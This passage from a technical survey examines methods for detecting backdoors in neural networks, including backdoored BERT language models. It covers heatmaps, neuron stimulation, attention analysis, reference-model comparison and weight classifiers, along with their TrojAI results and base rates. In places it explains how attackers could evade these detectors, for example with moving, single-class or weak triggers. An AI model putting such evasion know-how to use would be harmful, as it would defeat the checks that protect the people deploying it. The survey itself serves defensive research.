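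| Smoothness only | 1.36 | none |
| XOR replaced by mean squared error | 2.48 | 20, 26 |
| XOR replaced by structural similarity | 1.79 | none |

Huang and colleagues write that each feature can detect the target in most cases, but two of the three failed here. Most of the detection came from persistence, and the other features helped mainly by removing the two false flags. XOR worked better than two standard measures of the difference between images, despite its problems with parity.

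If persistence is so important, a trigger that appeared in a different place in each poisoned image could be much harder to detect, because the network would have no fixed area to highlight. None of the reported experiments include such a trigger.

### How much the results prove

The results are consistent across the backdoored networks, but these networks are very similar. All of them are small convolutional networks, and those trained on the same dataset have the same target label. If label 20 naturally has unusual heatmaps, weights that suit it might not work for another label. The clean GTSRB network's index of 1.34 suggests that label 20 is not very unusual, but this evidence comes from only one network.

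The tables contain only one clean network per dataset, far too few to estimate the method's false alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all clean networks would still have a one in four chance of correctly clearing both. The clean MNIST network also scored 1.77, fairly close to the threshold. Huang and colleagues criticise TABOR for having too many settings to tune, but NeuronInspect needs three weights and a threshold for the maps, and a defender would need several known clean networks to check these settings.

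NeuronInspect's developers ran the comparison with Neural Cleanse themselves. In its original experiments, Neural Cleanse could still detect a 14 × 14 trigger on GTSRB, but in this comparison it missed all four. The original researchers poisoned at least 10% of the training images instead of 1%, which may have left a clearer shortcut. Pang and colleagues criticise most studies in the field for testing only a few attacks and assuming that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. Both criticisms apply to NeuronInspect.

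An independent test partly supports the results. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Tang, Du and colleagues ran NeuronInspect, with its original weights, and Neural Cleanse on GTSRB networks. Both methods gave an index above 2 for a *BadNets* backdoor and for one planted with the Trojan Attack, which Huang and colleagues hadn't tried. These backdoors may have been easier to detect because 20% of the training data was poisoned. Neither method detected Tang, Du and colleagues' own attack, which adds a small module that stays inactive on clean images.

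Tang and colleagues suggest that the target's map is concentrated around the trigger because a tiny pattern there has a large effect on the output, and so a large gradient. This explains why the map would be compact and stable, but a large gradient also raises the map's L1 norm, which may be one reason sparseness did poorly on its own.

Huang and colleagues list 10,000 training images for GTSRB and 35,288 test images for MNIST. They probably swapped the two numbers, since MNIST has 10,000 test images and Tang and colleagues give 35,288 as the size of the GTSRB training set. This doesn't affect the detection results.

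Even when NeuronInspect is right, it gives the defender less information than Neural Cleanse does because, as Gao and colleagues note, it doesn't recover the trigger. The defender may get a hint of the trigger's location from the target label's heatmap, but can't use the heatmap to repair the network by unlearning. Running Neural Cleanse on the suspicious label alone would take a small part of the usual time, but that search may fail on the large triggers for which NeuronInspect is most useful.

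### Later detectors that start from a picture

Some later methods also look for signs of a backdoor in a picture computed from the model, but they change either the input or what the picture shows. *TrojanInterpret* (Pilipenko, Nutfullin and colleagues, 2023) keeps the gradient heatmap but adds random triggers to the clean images. It also uses versions of the images optimised to raise or lower the model's output. It turns the heatmap values into histograms, and a classifier trained on networks with and without backdoors predicts whether a new network has one.

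Pilipenko and colleagues tested the method on models from a 2022 competition whose organisers had made the backdoors hard to detect. The average AUC was 0.84 for faint noise across the whole image but only 0.57, little better than guessing, for patches, where NeuronInspect had its clearest successes. They attribute the poor result to the small area that a patch covers. A histogram also records how bright the pixels are but not their positions, which smoothness and persistence depend on. For the full-image noise, they also report an average accuracy of 96%, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.84 unless the test contained far more clean models than backdoored ones.

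Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking Interpretation*, doubt that heatmaps of single images are suitable for detecting backdoors. They argue that such a map can reflect the image more than the model. A panda on a chair and a queen on a throne may have similar outlines and get similar maps, although the model treats them very differently. They also claim that these maps can't identify a backdoor because nobody knows whether the image contains the trigger. NeuronInspect's results are evidence against such a general claim. NeuronInspect also compares maps for different labels on the same image, which removes some of the image's influence.

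Their alternative is one picture per label that doesn't depend on any single image. The program starts with a black picture. At each step, it averages the gradients that would push 128 images towards the chosen label and uses the average to update the picture. A limit on the picture's overall size encourages coherent shapes. After 650 steps, it uses the network's internal activity to remove noise, then repeats the process. Since the result is a pattern that moves many images towards one label, the method is closer to trigger inversion than to an ordinary heatmap.

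Akhtar and Jalwana trained three backdoored ImageNet networks with visible triggers. In one of them, a Nike logo made the network label images "castle", and the pictures generated for "castle" contained a recognisable trace of the logo. Unlike NeuronInspect, this method gives the defender a look at the trigger. But they present no automatic test for a suspicious picture and no false-alarm rate. Generating one picture took about 19 minutes for this type of network, so generating one for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels would take about 13 days.

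*TRIGS* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2023) reports a much larger test. Its method starts from a random image and changes it to make one label's logit as high as possible, then does the same to make the logit as low as possible. This produces two pictures per label without any clean images. A classifier trained on pictures from clean and backdoored networks then uses the whole set to classify the model as clean or backdoored. For models with many labels, the method can first summarise the pictures with statistics for each pixel position, such as the median and the maximum, so the classifier's input doesn't grow with the number of labels.

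The table shows AUC values on 200 test networks for each dataset. The ImageNet networks are vision transformers with 1,000 labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| MM-BD | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| TRIGS, highest logits | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| TRIGS, lowest logits | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| TRIGS, both | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| TRIGS, pixel statistics | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

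Pictures that minimise a label's logit were more useful than those that maximise it, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that the easiest way to make a network reject an ordinary label may be to add the trigger, because the trigger pushes the answer towards the target label. If so, traces of one trigger can appear in the pictures for many labels. NeuronInspect would not benefit from this, because it looks for a single label that differs from the rest.

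TRIGS has to be trained on many reference networks, at least 1,000 per dataset in the main experiments. In a separate test on Tiny ImageNet, Hussein and colleagues reduced this to 250 with little loss, but performance suffered with 100. When the reference networks had a different design from the inspected ones, the AUC was roughly between 0.8 and 0.9. The comparison doesn't include NeuronInspect, so it doesn't show how the three simple features would do on networks of this size.

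*Model X-ray* (2024) requires less access to the model. It uses only the predicted labels, without gradients or probabilities, to draw a two-dimensional picture of the regions belonging to different labels. These pictures show which label the model chooses, but not which pixels it relies on. The requirements of *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) are closer to NeuronInspect's. It needs the network's weights and a small set of clean inputs, which may differ from the training data.

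## Tracing suspect neurons with attributions for labels the model did not predict

NeuronInspect may not find a fixed area if the trigger changes position between images or is a photo filter that tints the whole image. Such a trigger might still act through a few neurons wherever it appears, so some methods examine neurons instead of pixels. They either stimulate the neurons directly or use attributions to decide which ones to suspect.

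### Stimulating one neuron at a time

*ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation; Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) is based on the medical technique of applying an electric current to part of the brain and observing the response. The program runs the network on a clean image, then changes one neuron's output while holding the other neurons in its layer at their observed values, and records how each label's score changes.

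In the paper's example, a network distinguishes aeroplanes from cars. One neuron has an activation of 20 for a clean picture of an aeroplane and 70 when the picture contains the trigger. Raising the activation to 70 increases the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, which changes the network's answer to "car". Because the trigger works on every image, the same jump should appear whichever clean image the program starts from, so one image per label is enough.

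Many ordinary neurons also raise some label's score. For each neuron and label, ABS takes the smallest rise across images of other classes. It then scores the neuron by subtracting the second-highest label's value from the highest. Suppose a neuron's smallest rise for "aeroplane" is 6. The neuron scores 6 if it affects no other label, but 1 if its smallest rise for "bird" is 5, as might happen with a neuron that responds to wings.

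ABS then runs its own trigger search, starting from the ten neurons with the highest scores. For each one, it looks for a small input pattern that strongly activates the neuron while leaving the rest of its layer unchanged. Liu and colleagues expect this to fail for most ordinary neurons, because the same parts of an image usually activate many of them at once. ABS builds the pattern using 30% of the clean images and tests it on the rest. If the network gives nearly all of those the same label once the pattern is added, it probably has a backdoor.

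The researchers tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks. In the backdoored ones, the recovered patterns worked on 77% to 100% of the test images. The lowest figure came from an object detector whose clean version reached only 5%. ABS also recovered working versions of two photo filters, with success rates of at least 90%. It was much faster than Neural Cleanse on most networks, taking 26 minutes rather than 14 hours on the deepest GTSRB network.

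The accuracy comparison is less reliable. Liu and colleagues list "detection" rates of 95% to 100% for ABS on triggers in the pixels, but these are average success rates of the recovered patterns, not the share of networks that ABS would flag. Some clean networks also came close to the threshold. On CIFAR-10, the best pattern for a clean network worked on up to 80% of images. Some of these patterns looked like antlers, which most of the dataset's deer have.

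The researchers also scanned 30 age and gender classifiers downloaded from a public repository. One pattern made an age classifier assign 88% of test images to the group aged 25 to 32, while the next-highest rate among the age classifiers was 57%. They considered the model suspicious or at least faulty, but had no way to confirm that anyone had planted a backdoor.

### The one-neuron assumption

ABS assumes that stimulating a single neuron is enough to make the model output the target label. If a backdoor needs two neurons to act together, stimulating each of them separately may not reveal it. Testing every pair would be slow, since a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs. ABS also assumes that the trigger works on images of every class and that each target label has only one trigger.

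Liu and colleagues tried three ways of training a network to hide the backdoor from ABS, for example by making the neurons in a layer respond as equally as possible. ABS still detected all these networks, but it had to examine 40 candidate neurons instead of 10. Gao and colleagues, however, write that an attacker can easily bypass ABS with a trigger spread across the image.

Gao and colleagues confusingly list ABS under online inspection, among methods that monitor a model while it runs. ABS belongs with Neural Cleanse and NeuronInspect, because it needs only the trained network and a few clean images, and Liu and colleagues designed it to scan models before anyone uses them.

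Reese and colleagues report that in later tests, adding Ex-Ray, a check that rejects patterns explained by natural differences between two classes, improved ABS's accuracy by 17% to 41%. In a TrojAI round on object detectors, scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model, but the time limit was ten minutes.

### Ranking the neurons for each label

Attributions offer a way to choose suspect neurons without stimulating each one separately. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, by Karan Sikka, Indranil Sur and colleagues at the research institute SRI International, computes them for labels that the network did not predict. On a clean stop sign, for instance, the program calculates how much each neuron contributes to the score for "speed limit". The inspection has five steps:

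1. The program runs a small set of clean images through the network. For one label, it computes the attribution of every neuron in the second-to-last layer and averages it over the images.
2. It ranks the neurons by this average.
3. It sets the highest-ranked neurons to twice the largest activation found in the layer, adding more neurons in order of rank. As it does so, it records the network's accuracy on the clean images.
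4. It repeats the process for every label, which gives one accuracy curve per label.
5. A second network, trained on curves from clean and backdoored models, decides whether the model has a backdoor.

In a backdoored network, exciting a few trigger neurons should have much the same effect as stamping the trigger on every image. Accuracy then drops steeply as the network assigns the target label to more images. If it assigns that label to every image, and the images are split equally among ten labels, accuracy is 10%. Sikka and colleagues expect accuracy to fall more gradually in a clean network.

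In the simplest case, a single layer of weights connects these neurons to the labels, and a neuron's attribution is its activation times its weight. Suppose a clean stop sign produces activations of 4, 1, 1 and 0.5 in four neurons, whose weights for "speed limit" are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 3. The attributions are 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 1.5, so the fourth neuron ranks highest even though it is the least active. The program sets that neuron's activation to 8, which adds 22.5 to the logit for "speed limit" and will probably change the model's prediction.

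### Why trigger neurons might respond to clean images

If a trigger neuron were inactive on clean images, its attribution would be zero whatever its weight, and the ranking would miss it. The method therefore works only if trigger neurons also respond to ordinary features. Sikka and colleagues claim that they do, and call such neurons "poly-semantic". In a backdoored network they examined, the neurons with high attributions for the target label on triggered images also had high attributions on clean ones. A heatmap for one of these neurons highlighted both the trigger and other parts of the image.

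These examples show that such neurons exist but not how common they are. The ranking would miss a backdoor that worked entirely through trigger-only neurons, like those Gu and colleagues found.

Sikka and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why the trigger should depend on only a few neurons. It assumes that the attacker trains the network to give the target label even when the trigger changes slightly, as it would in photographs taken from different angles. The proof considers two labels and a single final layer of weights. For a triggered image, each training step changes the weight wᵢ of neuron i in proportion to

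c·zᵢ − sign(wᵢ)·δ

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activation, c is +1 or −1 depending on which of the two labels the image should receive, and δ is the largest shift in activation that a small change to the trigger can cause. If c = 1, δ = 0.5 and the weights are positive, a neuron with an activation of 2 gains weight in proportion to 1.5, while one with an activation of 0.2 loses weight in proportion to 0.3. Over many steps, only the strongly activated neurons keep their influence.

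The theorem supports only part of the method. Its proof treats a neuron's weight as its attribution, so it does not establish whether trigger neurons are active on clean images. The same reasoning also applies to ordinary features in a clean network trained to withstand small changes, so concentrated attributions do not prove that a network has a backdoor. The method therefore has to be judged by its results.

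### Results on four sets of networks

Sikka and colleagues tested the method on 810 MNIST networks and about 1,000 networks from each of the first three TrojAI rounds, which used artificial traffic signs. Half the networks in each set had a backdoor. Round 1 had five labels and three network designs, and every trigger was a coloured polygon that worked on all classes. Rounds 2 and 3 had up to 25 labels and 23 designs. They also used photo filters as triggers, and some triggers worked on only one or two source classes. The networks in round 3 were also trained to resist adversarial examples.

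The table shows AUC values. Cassandra, another detector, computes a noise pattern that makes a network misclassify many images, then passes the pattern to a trained classifier.

| Method | MNIST | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual attributions, integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Counterfactual attributions, gradient times activation | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
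| Cassandra | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The new method was clearly better than Cassandra only in round 2. Its lead over Neural Cleanse is large in every set, but the comparison is uneven. Neural Cleanse evaluates each network by comparing that network's labels with one another, while the new method's second network was trained on hundreds of models from the same set. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index also had only five labels to compare in round 1.

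Even so, an AUC of 0.50 seems too low. The researchers scored each network 1 if Neural Cleanse flagged it and 0 if not. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored networks, the AUC of this score equals its accuracy. Shen and colleagues got a much better result from Neural Cleanse in the same round, so its performance seems to depend heavily on its setup. Their own method, K-Arm, is stronger on the more varied sets, with an accuracy of around 90% in rounds 2 and 3.

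### When a backdoor shows on clean images

The averages combine results that differ greatly between types of backdoor. Sikka and colleagues divided the round 2 networks by three properties and tested a slightly weaker version of their method on each group.

| Property | Group | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger type | Polygon patch | 0.83 |
| | Photo filter | 0.65 |
| Source classes | One | 0.55 |
| | Two | 0.63 |
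| | All | 0.95 |
| Poisoning rate | 0.29 or more | 0.78 |
| | Below 0.29 | 0.62 |

The number of source classes matters most. The result for one source class is indistinguishable from guessing, given the standard deviation of 0.06 across repeated tests. If a trigger has to work on every class, the network needs a connection to the target label strong enough to outweigh the features of any object. Exciting the neurons in that connection should then disrupt the classification of every image. If the trigger is a sticker that works only on stop signs, the network also has to detect the stop sign. It may do this with neurons that respond to the combination of sign and sticker, which would be inactive on clean images.

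Sikka and colleagues say the score is lower for filters because their effect is spread over the whole picture, which makes the responsible neurons harder to locate. But ABS recovered filters in networks where the trigger worked on all classes, so some of the difficulty in round 2 may come from filters that worked on only one or two classes. The results can't show whether this is so, because each comparison separates the networks by one property and mixes the others.

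The dividing line of 0.29 for poisoning rates is also discouraging, because it is far above the usual rates in the literature. Overall, the evidence suggests that a backdoor leaves a usable trace on clean images when the attacker uses a high poisoning rate and a compact trigger that affects every class. An attacker who needs to misdirect only one class can avoid most of that trace.

### The example models behind the verdict

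Sikka and colleagues first considered a simpler final step, which was to measure the steepest fall in accuracy among the labels. They write that this does not generalise to networks with different designs and numbers of labels. The trained network handles this variety better because it summarises each curve separately and then combines the summaries, regardless of their number or order.

However, someone has to supply example networks to train the detector. The researchers used 80% of each set for training, or 648 networks for MNIST and 800 for round 1. They tested on other networks from the same set, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a model from elsewhere. Universal litmus patterns have the same drawback. Reese and colleagues report that the accuracy of another SRI detector with a trained final step rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of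 example models.

### Attributions in game-playing agents

SRI's team in the TrojAI programme later applied attributions to reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) looks for differences in how clean and backdoored agents evaluate what they observe. In the TrojAI tests, the agents had to cross a simulated world while avoiding lava.

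According to Reese and colleagues, the detector uses only clean observations. It calculates how a small change in each part of an observation would affect the score of every possible action and the agent's estimate of its future reward. A classifier trained on known clean and backdoored agents then takes these gradients and a measure of how undecided the agent is as input. In one example, a clean agent's gradients included negative attributions that discouraged it from stepping into lava, which were missing from a backdoored agent's gradients.

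The detector reached an AUC of 0.99 on one set of agents and 0.98 on another with randomised environments, without being adjusted for the second set. These results are much better than those for traffic signs. They show that gradients on clean inputs can sometimes reveal a backdoor reliably. But both sets used versions of the same lava world, and the detector needed observations from long stretches of play.

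### Attention that moves to the trigger

The team also studied attention, the mechanism a transformer network uses to relate the words in a sentence. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns every word a set of weights, adding up to one, that determine how much information it takes from each word in the sentence. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) examined versions of the language model BERT that classify reviews as positive or negative. They found heads in which most words had their largest weight on the same word or punctuation mark. When they inserted the trigger, these largest weights often moved to it.

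On film reviews, this happened in 86% of the backdoored models and 1% of the clean ones, in at least one head that normally focused on punctuation or other separators. The figures were 79% and 10% for heads that focused on strongly positive or negative words. Switching off all the affected heads raised accuracy on triggered reviews by only 22 to 32 percentage points across four datasets. The models still got most of these reviews wrong, so much of the backdoor's effect must pass through other parts of the network.

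The attention in these heads looks normal on clean sentences, so a defender has to insert possible triggers. This makes the approach closer to ABS than to counterfactual attributions. The detector, AttenTD, adds each of 5,486 neutral words to clean sentences and keeps the words that change the model's answer on at least 90% of the sentences. It also combines the five most effective words into phrases. If one of these words or phrases attracts the attention of several heads, AttenTD reports a backdoor.

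AttenTD's AUC was between 0.94 and 0.97 on the four datasets, compared with 0.46 to 0.57 for Neural Cleanse. Both results are less informative than they look. The researchers took their trigger words and phrases from a published collection of neutral words that also appears to be the source of AttenTD's word list, so AttenTD was unusually likely to try the right word. Neural Cleanse had almost no chance of detecting the backdoors because these models have only two labels.

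Later detectors combine these signals or replace them. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) scores each word using both attention and gradients, and reports that the combined score separates clean from triggered sentences more sharply than either score alone. The method requires a sentence that contains the trigger, so it is a check for a running model. *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses final-layer logits instead of attention because they are easier to compare between models built for different language tasks. The detector still inserts words into sentences and needs example models to train its classifier.

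## Outlying labels that are not backdoors, and backdoors that do not stand out

Most of the methods described so far infer a backdoor when one label is much easier to reach than the rest or responds much more strongly. This inference can fail because a clean model may also have an unusual label, and an attacker may plant a backdoor that leaves every label looking normal.

### How often a flag is right

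Even with HTell's detection rate of 99.03% and false-alarm rate of 2.11%, most flags can be wrong. Suppose a defender uses it to scan 100,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor. It will flag about 99 of the backdoored models and 2,108 of the clean ones, so only 4.5% of the flags will be right. If one model in ten has a backdoor, 84% will be right. In general, if π is the share of models with a backdoor, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

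πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

If one model in 1,000 is backdoored, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the flags to be right. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector is that good would take about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms, whereas HTell's rate was measured on 426. Competition results also don't show how often flags would be right when backdoors are rare, because organisers usually put backdoors in about half the models, and the AUC doesn't depend on that share.

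A flag can still help the defender choose which models to examine more closely. In the example, it raises the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to 4.5%, while a pass lowers it to about one in 100,000. Suppose the defender then runs a second detector, which catches 90% of backdoors and flags 5% of clean models. About 89 backdoored and 105 clean models will fail both tests, so 46% of the models flagged twice will have backdoors. But this calculation assumes that the detectors' errors are independent, and results from TrojAI suggest that they often aren't.

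### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Reese and colleagues describe a search for clean models that at least half of the competing teams' best detectors had misclassified. In nine of the first twelve TrojAI rounds, such models made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. In round 5, for instance, they were 36 of the 252 clean models.

The testers compared the training settings of the misclassified clean models with those of 10,000 random, equally large groups of clean models. In some rounds, the misclassified models had undergone stronger adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a model harder to fool. In round 5, half of them had been trained on grocery reviews, one of eleven datasets. These patterns suggest that the detectors' errors had common causes, but many other clean models had the same settings and caused no false alarms.

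One possible cause is a natural Trojan, a trigger-like weakness that a model learned by itself. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have a football pitch and military bases rarely do, so the model may learn to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. Someone could then disguise a base by building a pitch next to it. The testers prefer the term "natural vulnerability", because "Trojan" implies that somebody intended the weakness.

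To find out how strong such weaknesses are, they searched for trigger-like patches in the traffic-sign classifiers from round 11. They optimised patches of three sizes, placed on the sign or in the background, and repeated each search five times. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, about as much as the planted triggers did.

The patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models, except for some small patches on backdoored models that succeeded more than 80% of the time. In many of these cases, the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. When it started from a class the attacker had targeted, 73% of these highly successful patches sent images to the attacker's chosen label. Apart from such rediscoveries, no small patch on the sign exceeded 80%, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. Patches of random noise of the same size rarely reached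 10%, so covering part of the sign was not enough to fool the models.

The difference between clean and backdoored models is smaller in object detectors. According to Reese and colleagues, a search can find patches that work more than half the time on clean detectors, while the triggers it recovers from backdoored ones often work only 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also uses the model's confidence in each box it draws.

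Reese and colleagues draw conflicting conclusions about natural weaknesses. After the patch experiment, they write that these weaknesses did not appear to distort the programme's measurements, but in their closing chapter they say that such weaknesses often led to false positives. Neither the patch experiment nor the study of misclassified models shows which conclusion is right. The first measured how well patches worked but didn't check whether detectors flagged the most vulnerable clean models. The second started from the false alarms and didn't confirm that those models had a natural Trojan.

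A third experiment looked for weaknesses in ordinary features of satellite images. The testers trained a vision transformer to sort the images into about 60 categories, such as airports and hospitals, and compared its error rates under different conditions. For two groups of n and n′ images with error rates p and p′, and an error rate of p* for both groups together, the score is

(p − p′) / √[p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)]

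For military facilities, the error rate for images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate for the rest of the day by 14.3 standard errors. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is not necessarily large, because the number of standard errors also grows with the number of images. Error rates of 20% and 10%, for example, are 6.3 standard errors apart with 1,000 images in each group and 19.8 apart with 10,000. The testers also assumed that time of day was unrelated to other features of the image, such as location. If satellites pass over different regions at different times, the errors may be due to the region rather than the hour.

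### Whether the cause matters

A buyer who wants a safe model may not care whether someone planted a weakness or the model learned it by accident. If a small patch makes the model read stop signs as speed limit signs, anyone who finds the patch can use it in either case. The remedy may also be the same, since a defender can train the model to ignore the patch. A detector that flags a clean model because of such a patch is wrong about tampering, but it has still found a fault.

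The cause matters more when the buyer decides what to do next. A backdoor is evidence that someone in the supply chain is dishonest, so the buyer should distrust the supplier's other models too. Accusing someone of dishonesty because of a natural weakness would be a serious mistake. If the weakness is natural, other models trained on similar data may share it, and changing suppliers may not help. Someone who wants to exploit a natural weakness must also find it first, whereas an attacker who planted a trigger already knows it.

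An outlying label can also be harmless, for example if its class had unusually many training images. Before rejecting a model, a defender should therefore check whether the suspected trigger works on new images and how well similar patterns work on comparable clean models.

### One trigger with a different target for each class

The *BadNets* attack that makes a model classify each digit as the next one up is a backdoor that leaves no outlying label. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, the trigger moves every image to a new label, but each label still receives a tenth of the images. No label becomes easier to reach from all the others, so Neural Cleanse has no general shortcut to find. The Scalable Trojan Scanner flags only triggers with low entropy scores, and this trigger has the highest possible score, log₂ 10 or about 3.32, because the labels stay evenly spread.

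Searching over class pairs should work better because the trigger creates a shortcut for ten of the 90 pairs. The statistical test by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis leaves out the nine largest values when it estimates what is normal, so only one abnormal pair would remain in the estimate.

A defender who has suitable clean models can also compare the whole model with them, as HTell's developers did for backdoors of this kind.

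### Triggers made of ordinary things

In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a natural feature or a whole category of images unrelated to the model's task, rather than a pattern added to an image. For example, an attacker could add photographs of fruit and vegetables, labelled "horse", to the training data of an animal classifier. Any similar photograph would then activate the backdoor, and a search would have no fixed pattern to recover.

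In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) imagine a consumer-protection authority that secretly orders a model from a company that trains networks for customers. The authority supplies the training data and knows the training method, so it can train clean and backdoored versions of its own. It then checks whether the company's model behaves like the clean ones.

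The researchers trained sets of 14 clean and 14 backdoored networks. For each backdoored network, they chose a class at random and added images from an unrelated category to it. They excluded the category that a clean network was already most likely to assign to that class, since that category would have been close to a natural Trojan.

To compare two networks, the authority gives both the same images. If z₁ and z₂ are the lists of logits they produce for an image, the cosine distance is

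1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

The distance for an image is zero when the two networks' logits have the same proportions, even if one network's are all twice as large. The distance between the networks is the standard deviation of these distances over all the images. A network's score is its median distance from the clean reference networks, and the authority flags the network if the score exceeds a threshold.

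Berta and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Guessing gives a J of 0 on average, and perfect classification gives 1. The table compares their method, run on ordinary test images, with K-Arm and with SODA, a detector for semantic backdoors that looks for an outlying class. The "robust" networks had undergone adversarial training. A dash means the researchers didn't report a result.

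| Networks | Reference models | K-Arm | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 1.00 | −0.07 | 0.64 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes), ordinary | 0.86 | 0.00 | – |
| Imagenette, robust | 1.00 | 0.00 | – |

K-Arm probably failed because it searches for a small trigger, which these backdoors don't have. The method from *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* classified every CIFAR-10 network as clean. Its highest score was 14.22, below its threshold of 100.

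Some backdoored networks had an unusual class that attracted many unrelated images, including ones from categories the researchers had not used for the backdoor. But clean networks also had classes that attracted far more unrelated images than others, so this would be an unreliable sign of a backdoor.

The researchers also planted backdoors in all ten CIFAR-10 classes at once, each with its own category of unrelated images. Although this differs from using one trigger with ten targets, it also leaves a detector with no normal classes for comparison. SODA's J was only 0.14 for ordinary networks and 0.21 for robust ones. Comparing the networks with clean reference networks gave a J of 1.00 for both, because poisoning every class made the backdoored networks differ more from the clean ones.

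These results come from small sets of networks. Classifying all 28 correctly gives a J of 1.00, but the lower limit of its 95% confidence interval is 0.80. The method did worse on a face-recognition task with 100 people, where J was 0.50 with test images and 0.71 with training images. With random noise, J was −0.43, which is worse than guessing. Because the result depends on the images, an authority would have to know in advance which ones to use.

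The authority also has much more information than someone who downloads a finished model. The researchers estimate that preparing the reference networks takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one network, although the authority can reuse them. The authority may also flag an honest but careless company, or one that saved money by cutting the training short. A company that suspects a test can deliver a clean model and continue cheating its other customers.

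### Triggers that usually fail

An attacker with many opportunities doesn't need a reliable trigger. If a trigger has an independent 20% chance of working on each image, an attacker who tries ten different images has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Neural Cleanse searches for patterns that work on at least 99% of images, so it may have to enlarge such a trigger until it no longer looks unusual. A weak trigger is also harder to distinguish from a natural Trojan.

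Reese and colleagues ran every detector submitted to a TrojAI round on backdoored question-answering models that the organisers had left out of that round because the triggers were too weak. A model qualified only if it scored above 0.75 for giving the attacker's answer when the trigger was present, and most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The median drop in AUC on these models was less than 0.05.

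The small drop surprised the testers. The rejected models came from the same organisers as the accepted ones, so training may have left similar traces in their weights even where the trigger usually failed. An attacker who aimed for a low success rate from the start might leave fewer traces. In a later language-model round, some detectors did much worse on models with weaker triggers.

### Comparing models by their weights

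In weight analysis, the defender collects clean and backdoored example models and computes statistics for each layer's weights, such as the mean, the largest value and the overall size. The defender then trains a classifier on these statistics to tell the two groups apart, and uses it to check new models. Unlike the final-layer methods described earlier, this method does not need an outlying label, and it can also be used on models without a list of labels.

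Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, found that the average size of a model's weights was no better than guessing for identifying backdoored image classifiers from TrojAI. The researchers had expected backdoored models to have larger weights, because a small trigger has a large effect. A classifier that considered the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights did contain some information about the backdoor.

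Their own method looks at individual weights. For models of the same design, it has four steps:

1. If all the models started from the same pretrained network, the program subtracts that network's weights, so that only the changes remain.
2. It divides each block of weights by its standard deviation.
3. It finds the 25 blocks that best separate clean from backdoored examples, and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them.
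4. It multiplies each of these weights by a coefficient learned from the examples and adds up the results. The higher the sum, the more likely the model is to have a backdoor.

This assumes that a weight in one position has the same function in every model. That is roughly true of models that started from the same network, but not of models trained from random weights. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves a network's behaviour unchanged but moves its weights to new positions. For models trained from random weights, Huster and colleagues therefore sort each block by size, so that (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) both become (1, 2, 3). This raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of MNIST networks and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a set of GTSRB networks. But sorting also discards useful information, and it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one type of network that had started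 from shared weights.

The table shows the AUC of the unsorted version on hidden models from six TrojAI rounds, next to the best result from any other method.

| Round and task | Example models | Linear weights | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, game-playing agents | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
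| 15, question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, game-playing agents | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The other teams generally adapted their methods to each round, while Huster and colleagues used the same one throughout. Their method failed in round 13, where the hidden models had different data and triggers from the examples. A new trigger alone does not always cause failure, since in a smaller test the sorted version learned from networks with one kind of trigger and detected another kind with an AUC of 0.83 to 1.00.

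The method generally needs about 50 example models of each design. It gives the defender only a probability, not a trigger or target label to investigate. Huster and colleagues and Reese and colleagues both report that backdoors are harder to find in large networks that perform simple tasks, perhaps because such networks have many spare weights in which to hide the changes. Huster and colleagues suggest using models no larger than the task requires.

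### What the hidden tests showed

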